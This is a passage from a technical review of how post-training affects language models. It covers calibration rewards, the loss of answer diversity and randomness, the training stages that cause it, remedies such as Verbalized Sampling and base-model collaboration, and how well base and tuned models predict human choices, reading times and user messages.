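An answer with a 70 per cent chance of being correct earns 0.49 on average if the model gives its confidence as 70 per cent, but 0.45 if it gives 90 per cent. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals the true chance p, and it is then p². Because p² rises with p, the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the idea by also using the confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning.

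*SanSi* applies a similar correction to the probabilities of a model that chooses among fixed options. It subtracts the probability of the chosen option from the reward for that option. In three training runs, calibration error was 0.064 to 0.093, compared with 0.079 to 0.100 for ordinary supervised training, and accuracy was similar. So reinforcement learning doesn't have to harm calibration if the reward penalizes unjustified confidence.

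These methods require each answer to be marked correct or incorrect. If a reward model or a hurried judge did the marking, the stated confidence would come to predict approval instead of correctness.

The base model's prompt can also distort a comparison of stated confidence. A base model needs worked examples to show it where to state its confidence, and if every example says "90 per cent", it will probably write "90 per cent" too. The examples should include low and high confidences and some wrong answers, and the tuned model should receive the same examples. The researcher can then group the stated numbers in the same way as probabilities and report a separate calibration error for each. For hedges and refusals, which have no numbers to group, the researcher can compare the accuracy of hedged and unhedged answers, and have the model attempt the questions it declined and count how many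 it answers correctly.

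## Measuring variety, randomness and originality

Nakkiran and colleagues measured a model's confidence by sampling 50 answers to one question and counting how many agreed. Samples like these also show how much a model's answers vary. Agreement on a factual question is good if the model is right. But a writer who asks for ten story ideas wants ten different ones, and tuned models often repeat the same few. Researchers call this diversity collapse or mode collapse (in statistics, the mode is the most common value).

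### Wording, meaning and quality

To compare two models, a researcher gives both the same prompts, draws the same number of answers to each prompt, and compares the answers with one another. Measures of wording count how many different words and short phrases the answers contain. Measures of meaning usually rely on an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The variety of a set of answers is the average distance between them:

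variety in meaning = average over all pairs of (1 − cosine similarity of the two answers)

This is 0 if all the answers mean the same and close to 1 if they have nothing in common.

The researcher can also sort the answers into groups that mean the same thing. If p is the share of answers in a group, then:

chance that two answers match = Σ p²

Dividing 1 by the chance that two answers match gives the effective number of answers. Suppose a user asks for a summer destination in the United States. A base model that names five places equally often has a 20 per cent chance of a match, so its effective number is 5. A tuned model that names Yellowstone 90 per cent of the time and Maine otherwise has an 82 per cent chance of a match, so its effective number is 1.2. The Vendi score gives a similar number, but it is calculated from the similarities between answers, without sorting them into groups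 first.

Variety in wording can rise while variety in meaning falls. When Karouzos and colleagues had versions of Olmo 3 write stories, variety in wording rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of the rise in wording variety may be only because the base model repeated phrases within its stories.

Quality needs a separate score from variety, because gibberish is also varied. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3-8B and its tuned version answer each of a set of open-ended chat prompts ten times. To measure variety, they grouped answers with the same meaning and counted the groups. They used a reward model to score quality.

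| Model | Groups among ten answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.13 | 1.28 |
| Tuned | 2.58 | 7.62 |

The base model was 3.15 times as varied, and the tuned model's reward was 5.95 times as high. The reward ratio depends on where the scale's zero is set, which is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score would shrink the ratio to 1.6 without changing any answers. The variety ratio is also imperfect, because an irrelevant reply counts as a group of its own and so adds to the measured variety.

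The temperature also affects the result. Karouzos and colleagues ran every model at 0.6, although the recommended setting for Olmo 3 Base is 1.0, so they probably understate how varied the base model's output is in normal use. It is fairer to run each model at several temperatures and compare their variety at the same quality, as Wang and colleagues did in their main experiments.

### Random numbers and games

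Some tasks require unpredictable answers. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models with four tuned versions of each. One was Meta's Llama-Instruct. The other three came from Tulu 3, an open post-training recipe, and were taken after its SFT, DPO and final reinforcement learning stages.

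West and Potts first asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid replies from each. The base models spread their replies fairly evenly. The tuned models all favoured 7, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. The tuned models' scores on χ², a standard measure of unevenness, were roughly ten or more times higher than the base models'. People asked for a random number also tend to say 7. It was the base models' most common answer too, though by a much smaller margin, so tuning seems to have strengthened an existing tendency.

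When the models wrote ten numbers in one reply, the three larger Tulu models spread them more evenly than the base model did, but they did so by avoiding repeats. A random sequence of ten such numbers most often has three repeats, and only about one in 650 has none. The base models' sequences also most often had three repeats, while every tuned model's sequences most often had no repeats.

The games were harder. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent was a program that could see the model's probabilities and always played the move that beats the likeliest one. Suppose a model plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. The opponent always plays paper, so the model loses 50 per cent of rounds, ties 25 and wins 25, for a net score of −25. A model that chose evenly would average 0. In hide-and-seek, the opponent searched the likeliest of seven hiding places, and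 a model that chose evenly would win six rounds in seven, a net score of 71.4. These are the net scores for the models with 70 billion parameters:

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Even choice | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, SFT only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The smaller base model also beat its four tuned versions at both games. In rock-paper-scissors, the tuned models became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, much as people grow confident when things go well.

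The tests are useful as a diagnosis, even though few real opponents can read a model's probabilities and an assistant that can run code doesn't need to make up random numbers. The base models' lead is more striking because the models were given no worked examples, and base models normally do worse without them.

But a model can spread its answers evenly without following an instruction to be random. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) also asked for uneven distributions. One prompt listed five options with probabilities of 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10 per cent and asked for a single draw. They repeated each request 200 times and measured the error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the target and observed shares. Across five target distributions, the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and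 Qwen2.5-7B had average errors of about 0.20, while the tuned versions had average errors of 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54 respectively.

On the 50-20-10-10-10 target, however, the base models' errors were 0.30 to 0.36, no better than the 0.30 a model would get by choosing evenly among the options, regardless of the percentages. The tuned Qwen model's error was 0.50, exactly what it would get by always giving the most likely option. The base models did better overall, but there is little sign that they used the percentages on this target.

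### Four-line poems

Originality is harder to score automatically, so West and Potts had crowd workers compare poems. The larger base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tulu model each wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. For each topic, the workers compared pairs drawn from 15 poems, five per model. In separate sets of comparisons, they chose which poem was more original, which was more pleasant and which they preferred.

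The base model's poems won all four contests for originality, one of the four for preference, and none for pleasantness. One of its coffee poems is about adenosine and neurotransmitters, while the examples from both tuned models open with the aroma. Across the poems, preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. If raters generally choose this way, training on their choices would favour pleasant poems but not original ones.

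The rankings are rough because the sample is small, with 20 poems per model and about eight comparisons per poem in each contest. If the three models were equally original, a given model would win all four contests about once in 81 tries, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But each contest counts only the best poem, which favours a model whose poems vary widely in originality over a more consistent one. The base model's poems were also the least liked overall, with a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15.

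### Which training stage loses the variety

Karouzos and colleagues used the public checkpoints of Olmo 3 to find out which stages of training reduce variety. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, from summaries and code to stories and contested moral questions. When a model reasoned in writing first, they measured only its final answer. The table shows the average change in variety of meaning at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's variety.

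| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

In both the Think and Instruct lines, the average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective answers out of 16 to about 1.8. Almost all of Think's drop happened during SFT, whereas much of Instruct's came during DPO. Karouzos and colleagues link this difference to the SFT data. Two reasoning models wrote the examples for Think, while those for Instruct came from a wider range of sources.

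Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think model, which had already lost 62 points, so the −38 for Instruct means that training on the new examples brought back 24 points. The Instruct examples also leave out the written reasoning and include calls to software functions, so the two datasets differ in more than their number of sources. The comparison fits the idea that more sources preserve more variety, but nobody has tested it here by changing only the number of sources.

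Reinforcement learning raised variety slightly in Think and lowered it in Instruct, where it removed 37 per cent of the base model's variety on GSM8K, the school mathematics test. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had so little variety left that training without a KL penalty could only help it rediscover other answers. Models trained directly from the base with reinforcement learning alone kept 93 per cent of its variety on average, but they solved only 50 to 61 per cent of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 93 per cent for Think. Making Think skip its written reasoning didn't restore its variety.

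A preference test can miss this loss of variety. A language model judge preferred the stories from Think and Instruct to those from the base model more than 97 per cent of the time. Yet the base model's 16 stories for a prompt amounted to 6.9 effective stories, and the tuned models' to only about 2.6. The judge compared one story from each model at a time, so its choices could not reflect how similar a model's stories were to one another. A tuned model is the better choice for someone who wants a single story, but may not be for someone who wants a varied collection.

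The loss may matter most for questions on which people reasonably disagree. On PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial subjects, Think lost 78 per cent of the base model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues caution that they measured how far answers spread, but not which viewpoints disappeared.

### Fewer errors or fewer ideas

Some of the lost variety is no loss at all. If a base model answers a sum with 12, 15 and 40, and its tuned version always says 15, the tuned model is less varied because it makes fewer mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects by also measuring variety among the correct answers alone:

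share due to real narrowing = fall in variety among correct answers / fall in variety among all answers

Suppose variety among all answers falls from 0.30 to 0.15, and among correct answers from 0.20 to 0.12. The share is then 0.08/0.15, or 53 per cent, and the removal of errors accounts for the rest. On real tasks the share differed widely:

| Task | Share due to real narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
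| Mathematics (three tests) | 57 to 64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

The low figures for code depend on the measure. An embedding model made for prose can score two programs as similar even when they work differently. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of the programs instead, Think's correct solutions were more uniform than the base model's.

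When a model's correct answers become less varied, asking it the same question repeatedly also helps less. A common method is to take the most frequent of several answers. With 16 answers to each GSM8K problem, this raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by 0.4, though the base model still scored lower, at about 80 per cent compared with Think's 93. On TruthfulQA the method made every model worse, because the most frequent answer was often the misconception the question was designed to elicit.

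### Why tuning narrows the answers

Preference tuning turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what happens when raters disagree. Suppose 80 per cent of them prefer answer A to answer B, and the model starts out giving the two equally often. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward for A is higher by log(80/20), or log 4. The formula for the tuned model then gives:

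odds of A against B after tuning = 4^(1/β)

With β at 0.1, the odds that the model gives A rather than B are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, though a fifth of the raters preferred B. A 55 to 45 split among raters becomes 88 to 12 in the model's answers.

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty because it controls two terms with one setting, β. One term keeps the model close to where it started, and the other rewards variety. Without any penalty, the best solution would be to give A every time. Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which leaves the reward for variety very weak. Raising β would strengthen that reward but also hold the model closer to its starting point.

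Favouring the majority can be useful when the minority votes are mistakes. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used for some experiments, raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time, and much of that disagreement is probably noise.

The raters' taste may be another cause. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people systematically favour familiar text. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) summarise the evidence in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*: raters tend to choose answers with a higher probability under a base model, even when the alternatives are equally correct.

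To see what this does, suppose the reward is the sum of an answer's quality and a bonus for familiarity, α × log base(y), where base(y) is its probability before tuning. Putting this reward into the formula for the tuned model gives:

tuned(y) ∝ base(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality/β)

When two answers are equally good, their quality factor is the same, so tuning only raises their old probabilities to a power. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, the power is 5. Two answers that the base model gave 60 and 40 per cent of the time then have weights of 0.6⁵ and 0.4⁵, or 88 and 12 per cent after rescaling. This is the same as sampling whole answers at a temperature of 0.2. These values of α and β are illustrative, and researchers have to estimate the real strength of the bias from raters' choices. Collecting more votes would not remove the bias, since even a perfect reward model would learn it.

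Neither explanation directly accounts for the 62 points that Think lost during SFT, because SFT involves no reward. SFT teaches a model to match its examples, so similar examples lead to similar answers. Recurring details can sometimes be traced to particular examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who followed the recurring pairing of a character called Elias with a lighthouse back to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model.

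Jang and colleagues found a more gradual decline in OLMo 2, whose average error in their sampling test rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. To check that the weights were responsible, not the prompt, they kept the prompt fixed and scaled the SFT stage's weight changes by different amounts before adding them to the base model. Adding the full change gave an error of 0.32, and adding 1.25 times the change gave 0.41. Further pretraining did not raise the error. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions more tokens, mostly not instructions, had an error of 0.17, compared with 0.20 for its base model.

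### Cases where tuned models are varied enough, or too varied

Tuning doesn't reduce variety in every test. Karouzos and colleagues cite Shypula and colleagues (2025), who found that preference-tuned models were more varied than others when only high-quality answers counted. This can be true even if tuning greatly reduces variety overall. For example, a base model might give ten different answers, two of them good, while its tuned version gives four different answers that are all good. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF clearly reduced variety in summaries, but they saw no meaningful difference in variety in instruction following.

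More variety isn't always better, either. Skobelev and colleagues compare a model with a target, such as a set of human answers:

collision ratio = chance that two model answers match / chance that two human answers match

A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people. At 2, it has half as many effective answers as people, and below 1 it is more varied than they are. Computer programs hardly ever match exactly, so the researchers measured how similar their structures were. They tested four tuned models on problems that also had accepted human solutions. Two Gemma models were less varied than people and two Qwen models were more varied, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. The study included no untuned models, so it doesn't show how tuning affected these four, but it does show that a tuned model isn't necessarily less varied than people on every task.

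Skobelev and colleagues also prove a link between variety and prediction. If p is the target distribution and q the model's, then:

|chance of a match under p − chance of a match under q| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

The KL divergence on the right is the model's excess log loss, the part that better prediction could remove. If the excess is 0.01 nats per answer, the chance of a match can be off by at most 0.1. So if a model predicts people's answers very well, its own answers must vary about as much as theirs. Preference tuning doesn't guarantee this, because it doesn't minimise log loss.

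This suggests that fine-tuning the model on many human answers could correct the problem. When Skobelev and colleagues did this with programs written by humans, the ratios of all four models moved towards 1, the Gemma models from above and the Qwen models from below. Too few examples can move the ratio further from 1. In similar experiments with survey answers, one model's ratio started close to 1 and rose as high as 2.22 before it improved, and the models all stayed within 10 per cent of the human level only after roughly 3,000 examples.

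### Describing a distribution instead of sampling from it

Most users can't retrain a model, and raising the temperature often fails. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between A and B with probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent, and it chose A in all 200 calls. At a temperature of 0, its log odds for the top option were as high as 14 for some target probabilities. Turning that into a 70–30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

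Rewording the request helped little. GPT-4o answered 42 in 78 per cent of requests for a random number from 1 to 100, and when the prompt ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52 per cent. Over five targets, the average error was 0.52 with a plain request and at least 0.43 with each of seven other prompts, some of which asked the model to reason step by step. But when the researchers asked the model to write out the whole distribution in one reply, the error fell to 0.03.

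Jang and colleagues conclude that the model represents distributions that it can't sample from. The results for these targets are limited evidence for that, because the prompt stated the probabilities and the model could copy them. Their test on opinion surveys is better evidence because the prompt did not contain the answer. Describing the distribution reduced the error there too. A user who needs random draws can therefore ask the model for the distribution once and use an ordinary program to draw from it.

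Verbalized Sampling, the remedy Zhang and colleagues propose, applies the same idea to open-ended writing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a model for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, then picking one at random according to those probabilities. Asking for five helps because the likeliest reply is then a list of five different jokes rather than the single most familiar one.

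In Verbalized Sampling, asking for a list of answers may add more variety than asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all the answers at once. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8 per cent of the possibilities after the plain request and 87.2 per cent when it also had to give probabilities. A Llama model with eight billion parameters covered 92.4 per cent after the plain request and 93.8 per cent with probabilities.

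Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested the approach on a narrow but familiar problem, which is that language models reuse a small stock of names, such as Elara and Elias, in their stories. They had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages. On average, two characters drawn at random from one model's ordinary stories shared a name 7.3 per cent of the time, about what 14 equally common names would produce. Banning the usual names didn't solve the problem, because the models repeated other names instead, and fewer than half as many of the names as before were ones that real people have.

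A three-step method worked much better. The model wrote the story with blanks for the names, then proposed several sets of names with probabilities, and a program picked one. This cut repetition by 89 per cent. When the program also kept count and avoided names that had come up often, the chance of a match fell to 0.4 per cent, and most of the names remained about as natural as before. The result covers only names, and the stories may still share a setting, such as a lighthouse.

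### Training for variety

Slocum and colleagues address the cause they identified, the two terms that share one setting. Soft Preference Learning gives each its own setting, so that training maximises:

average reward + α × entropy of the new model − β × cross-entropy with the old model

Here α sets the reward for variety and β sets the pull towards the old model. Ordinary RLHF and DPO are the special case in which the two are equal. The best solution becomes:

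tuned(y) ∝ old(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α)

In the example with the 80–20 split, doubling α from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the share of answer A from 99.9999 to 99.9 per cent. At an α of 1, the model would give A 80 per cent of the time, matching the raters. But the extra variety includes bad answers. In the wine-stain example, doubling α while keeping β at 0.5 would lower the share of correct advice from 91 to 68 per cent.

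The ratio α/β works like a temperature for whole answers. Ordinary temperature changes the odds of each token separately, so in a long text, as in Greenblatt's example, a small chance of a stray token at each step adds up. Slocum and colleagues saw this with a DPO model that kept writing about a Dr Amelia and her sick father. At a temperature of 1.4, one of its two sample stories turned into fragments of computer code. A model trained for variety, with α/β at 2, wrote about different doctors and relatives, and its sentences mostly made sense.

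In tests on Mistral-7B, Soft Preference Learning gave an equal or better trade-off between variety and quality than DPO at various temperatures, across all nine combinations of three variety measures and three quality measures. It also helped with hard mathematics problems, where trying different approaches is useful. On the hardest GSM8K problems, 84 attempts gave the same chance of at least one correct answer as 128 attempts with DPO. DPO did better on easy and medium problems. On multiple-choice questions, DPO made calibration worse than it had been before preference tuning, while Soft Preference Learning with a moderately higher α made it better than before, with similar accuracy.

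Other methods change the training data or the reward. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes three of them. DivPO selects good but rare answers as the preferred examples, Spectrum Tuning trains on many valid answers to the same request, and CRPO adds rewards for novelty and surprise.

### Letting the base model write some of the words

Wang and colleagues leave both networks unchanged and let them take turns within one answer. Their system, BACo, runs the base and tuned models side by side, and a simple rule decides which one supplies the next word. The best rule has two steps:

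1. If the tuned model's likeliest next token is punctuation or formatting, use the tuned model.
2. Otherwise, use the base model if its own likeliest token has a probability below a chosen threshold, and the tuned model if not.

When the top probability is low, many continuations are plausible, so it makes sense to take the next word from the base model. The tuned model still supplies the layout and the words that are nearly certain anyway. Raising the threshold means that more words come from the base model, which makes the answers more varied. In practice, the base model contributes most at the start, when a story could still develop in many ways, and less as the text goes on.

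On instructions, chat and stories, BACo offered a better range of trade-offs between variety and quality than the other methods Wang and colleagues tried, including higher temperatures and mixing whole answers from the two models. Choosing between the models at random mainly made the wording more varied. Combining two tuned models gave almost no benefit, so the gain seems to come from the base model.

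Four expert annotators also compared BACo with the tuned model alone. On NoveltyBench, a set of prompts designed to test variety, they found BACo's answers more varied in 79 per cent of comparisons and rated their quality at 4.04 out of 5, against 2.83 for the tuned model. BACo's lead was smaller on ordinary chat prompts, where they found its answers more varied in 64 per cent of comparisons and rated their quality at 3.83, against 3.44.

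The higher quality ratings are surprising because a reward model had scored the two systems almost equally, at 5.85 for BACo and 5.93 for the tuned model. The tuned model had scored 7.62 with default settings in the earlier test. The prompts may have been different, but the annotators may also have seen weaker output than the tuned model can produce.

BACo needs the weights of both models and enough memory to run them together, which rules it out for assistants whose developers never release the base model. With a high threshold, it also tends to cut answers short because one of the models produces an end marker too early. Wang and colleagues suggest detecting such answers by their length and generating them again.

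## Testing how well each model predicts people

Some uses require a language model to respond as a person would, mistakes included, so a correct, polite answer is a failure if few people would give it. Researchers try out survey questions on simulated respondents, developers test chatbots on simulated users, and trainee psychiatrists could practise on simulated patients.

To test how well a model predicts people, a researcher takes a record of what people did and calculates the model's log loss on their responses alone, with everything before each response as context.

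Suppose 70 per cent of people choose the safer of two gambles. A model that gives the safer gamble a probability of 70 per cent has a loss of 0.61, the lowest possible, while one that gives it 95 per cent has a loss of 0.93, worse than the 0.69 of a coin flip. Both models still favour the safer gamble, so both correctly predict 70 per cent of the choices.

The base model again needs a suitable prompt. QSTN's *Guide*, which accompanies software for running surveys on language models, recommends ending a multiple-choice question with a cue such as "Answer: (" so that the model replies with a letter. A researcher can also skip the written reply and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the letters with people's choices.

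### Psych-201

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, ran this test on Psych-201, a collection of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments. Each entry is a written transcript of one person's whole session. In one experiment, participants saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key for real words and another for invented ones. For testing, the team set aside a tenth of the participants in each dataset, up to 100.

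They compared base and post-trained models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families and reported the differences as Cohen's d:

d = (average loss after post-training − average loss of the base model) / standard deviation of the losses

They calculated d for each experiment and averaged the results, which gave 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. By the usual convention, even 0.2 is a small effect. If the two models' losses formed bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.11 would mean that a random loss from the tuned model was higher than a random loss from the base model 53 per cent of the time. Although these differences were small, the base model predicted people better in almost every direct comparison.

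The gap between instruction-tuned Qwen models and their base models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models got better at predicting people over these generations, so the tuned models may also have improved, but by less.

The prompt format doesn't explain the result, because the tuned models did even worse with their usual chat format. The main comparison left that format out for this reason. Binz and colleagues also added a short interview to the prompt, with details such as the participant's age, nationality and education, but this had little effect on predictions of individual responses (d between −0.02 and 0.02).

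### Overconfidence and the training target

When Binz and colleagues measured accuracy on experiments with a fixed set of choices, the post-trained models were also less accurate than their base models. Overconfidence alone does not explain this, because the 95 per cent model in the gambling example was too sure of the most likely response but no less accurate. Post-training had therefore changed which responses the models favoured. Tuned models are also less varied, so overconfidence may still account for part of their higher loss. Fitting a temperature to the tuned model's probabilities, as researchers do to repair calibration, would show how much.

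The gap was largest in experiments on reasoning and language. Binz and colleagues suggest that people reason with rules of thumb, that base models learn these rules from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. If most people get a trick question wrong, a model trained to answer it correctly will favour an answer that few of them gave.

Further training can also make a model predict people better. Centaur is a Llama model fine-tuned on Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. On experiments outside its training data, it predicted people better than its base model did, by an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). Since Centaur is also post-trained, the other models' loss of accuracy must depend on what they were trained to do. Some of Centaur's gain may come from familiarity with this kind of transcript, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that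 all post-training makes models less human-like.

Training on human data can make a model better at predicting people's answers while making its own answers vary too little. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave models short descriptions of real respondents to the World Values Survey and asked for their answers. The Llama 3.1 70B base model's answers varied too much, with a standard deviation 122 per cent of the human figure. After Tulu's SFT stage it was 59 per cent, while accuracy rose by less than a point. Ziaei then applied DPO to the tuned model using other questions from the survey. Accuracy rose from 49.7 to 57.9 per cent, but the standard deviation fell to 50 per cent of the human figure overall and 11 per cent for Nigeria. Giving the most common answer to every question would have scored 52.6 per cent, so training that rewards accuracy can also reward a model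 for ignoring differences between people.

Other fine-tuning on survey data has increased the spread of simulated answers. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), their average variance was 0.06 before fine-tuning and 0.09 after, compared with 0.10 for people. The full distributions still differed detectably from the human ones on nearly all 22 questions.

### Predicting text and producing it

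The loss of predictive skill extends to ordinary writing. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with their RLHF versions on nine collections of text, including research papers, news and chats with assistants. The RLHF versions were consistently worse at predicting the next token, even in the chats. The gap remained after the researchers trained both kinds of model further on text from each collection, so the skill was not easy to recover.

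Li and colleagues propose that RLHF models plan long answers around stock phrases. They sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts and looked for recurring runs of ten words or word pieces. On average, the most common run appeared in 60 per cent of an RLHF model's answers. Such phrases often came in the same order, like the headings of an outline, with more varied text between them. The base models' answers lacked this shared structure, even when the researchers adjusted the sampling so that both models used about as many different phrases overall.

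On this view, the trade-off may be fundamental, because a model that writes a long, coherent answer benefits from predicting what it will write later, while a model that predicts other people's text must allow for everything they might write. In the experiments, RLHF models continuing their own text gave the most likely token an average probability of nearly 90 per cent, compared with less than 70 per cent for the base models. This shows that RLHF models' own text does become predictable to them, but not that coherent writing requires this much repetition.

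The tuned models' prose is also easier to tell apart from human prose. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base and tuned models continue the openings of human-written abstracts, stories, opinion pieces, essays and news articles. They kept only continuations within 20 per cent of the original's length. At each word, they measured the longest run of words starting there that also appeared in a large collection of text from before 2023. In all five genres, the average run was longest in the human originals, shorter in the base models' continuations and shortest in the tuned models' continuations.

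Detectors of AI-written text showed a much larger difference. Pangram flagged 98.5 per cent of the tuned models' continuations and 9.2 per cent of the base models', while GPTZero flagged 84.5 and 2.9 per cent. Detectors mostly learn to recognise the style of assistants, so they may miss machine-written text in another style. Anand and colleagues had also removed broken base-model outputs before the test. The low rates for base models therefore don't show that these models write almost exactly like people.

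### Reading times

People slow down at words they don't expect, so reading times can test a model's predictions without relying on what anyone chooses or writes. Researchers usually measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, which is −log₂ of the probability a model gives it. A word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3. They first predict reading times from simple facts such as a word's length and frequency, then add surprisal and see how much the prediction improves.

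In *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023) tested how well 26 models predict people, using two sets of English reading data. They conclude that instruction tuning often makes the predictions worse, but their results are mixed. With surprisal as the measure, the tuned model did better than its base model in 8 of 14 comparisons. Tuning improved the Falcon models' predictions and worsened those of the GPT-3.5 models.

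A model that predicts text better doesn't necessarily predict human reading better either. Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, found that most models of current sizes predicted reading times best after about two billion training tokens, a tiny fraction of what developers now use. With more training, their predictions diverged from people's expectations, possibly because a model trained on far more text than anyone could read will predict names and facts that surprise most readers.

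Among base models, poorer predictors of text tend to match readers better. Tuning usually made models poorer predictors of text, yet in 32 of 34 comparisons the tuned models matched readers less well than this trend would suggest. As with Centaur, researchers can train models directly on the behavior they want to predict. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) describes a way to fine-tune models on reading times.

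### Simulated users

Developers often test a chatbot by asking another assistant to play the user. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that assistants play this part badly, and that better assistants can be worse at it. In one test, the simulated user had asked a multiple-choice question, and the chatbot replied that it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o stayed in the user's role 39 per cent of the time and otherwise started answering its own question. The smaller GPT-4o-mini stayed in the role 80 per cent of the time.

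The researchers created an alternative, UserLM-8b, by training a Llama 3 base model on about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. Given a short summary of what the user wanted, it learned to predict the user's messages instead of the assistant's, and to predict when the user would end the conversation. It stayed in the user's role 94 per cent of the time. As the chatbot, GPT-4o scored 74.6 per cent on mathematics and programming tasks when GPT-4o also simulated the user, and 57.4 per cent when UserLM-8b did.

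UserLM-8b phrases requests more like real users do, but this may not explain the whole drop. It also gave GPT-4o less of the information needed for the tasks and more often added demands of its own. No real users attempted the same tasks, so it isn't certain that 57.4 is closer to the score GPT-4o would get with real users.

Naous and colleagues measured how well each model predicted real users' messages by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the log loss, so lower is better. Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 48 as a base model and 21 after instruction tuning, so here the tuned model predicted people better. UserLM-8b, which was trained on users' messages, had a perplexity of 4.3. But this training worked better when it started from the base model than from the tuned one.

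A poor simulator can do more damage when developers use it to train an assistant as well as test one. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) points out that the choice of simulator then shapes the assistant people eventually use.

### Where tuned models predict people better

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared how well 120 pairs of base and tuned models predicted people's decisions. In games with several rounds, such as bargaining, the base model's predictions correlated better with what people did in 213 of 235 comparisons. In games with a single round, the tuned model predicted better in 57 comparisons and the base model in 14. For choices between lotteries, the tuned model predicted better in 62 and the base model in 28.

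The result could reverse within a game. Tuned models won 61 to 32 on the first round of bargaining, but base models won 82 to 4 on later rounds. Shapira and colleagues argue that tuning shifts predictions towards what people should do, which is often what they do in simple, isolated decisions. After a few rounds, people start to retaliate, return favours and act on the other player's reputation. The tuned models' first-round wins suggest that tuning did not simply destroy their knowledge about people.

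Another possible explanation is that base models are just better at continuing the pattern of a person's earlier decisions, which the prompt contains in later rounds. The transcripts in Psych-201 also contain earlier responses, so the same explanation could account for some of the gap that Binz and colleagues found.

Tuned models have another advantage when they can estimate the percentage of people who would choose each answer, instead of answering as individuals. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) asked tuned models for these percentages on questions from 20 datasets, and took base models' predictions from the probabilities they gave the answer options. On a scale where 0 is no better than predicting an even split and 100 is a perfect match with people, the best tuned model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 and the best base model 15.9. Claude's base model isn't public, so this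 comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning, but ordinary instruction tuning also improved Llama-3.1-70B, to 16.6. Centaur, the same Llama model trained on experiments instead, scored 8.5.

Across 13 matched pairs, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank as opinions became more divided, and on the most divided questions, tuning made the predictions worse.

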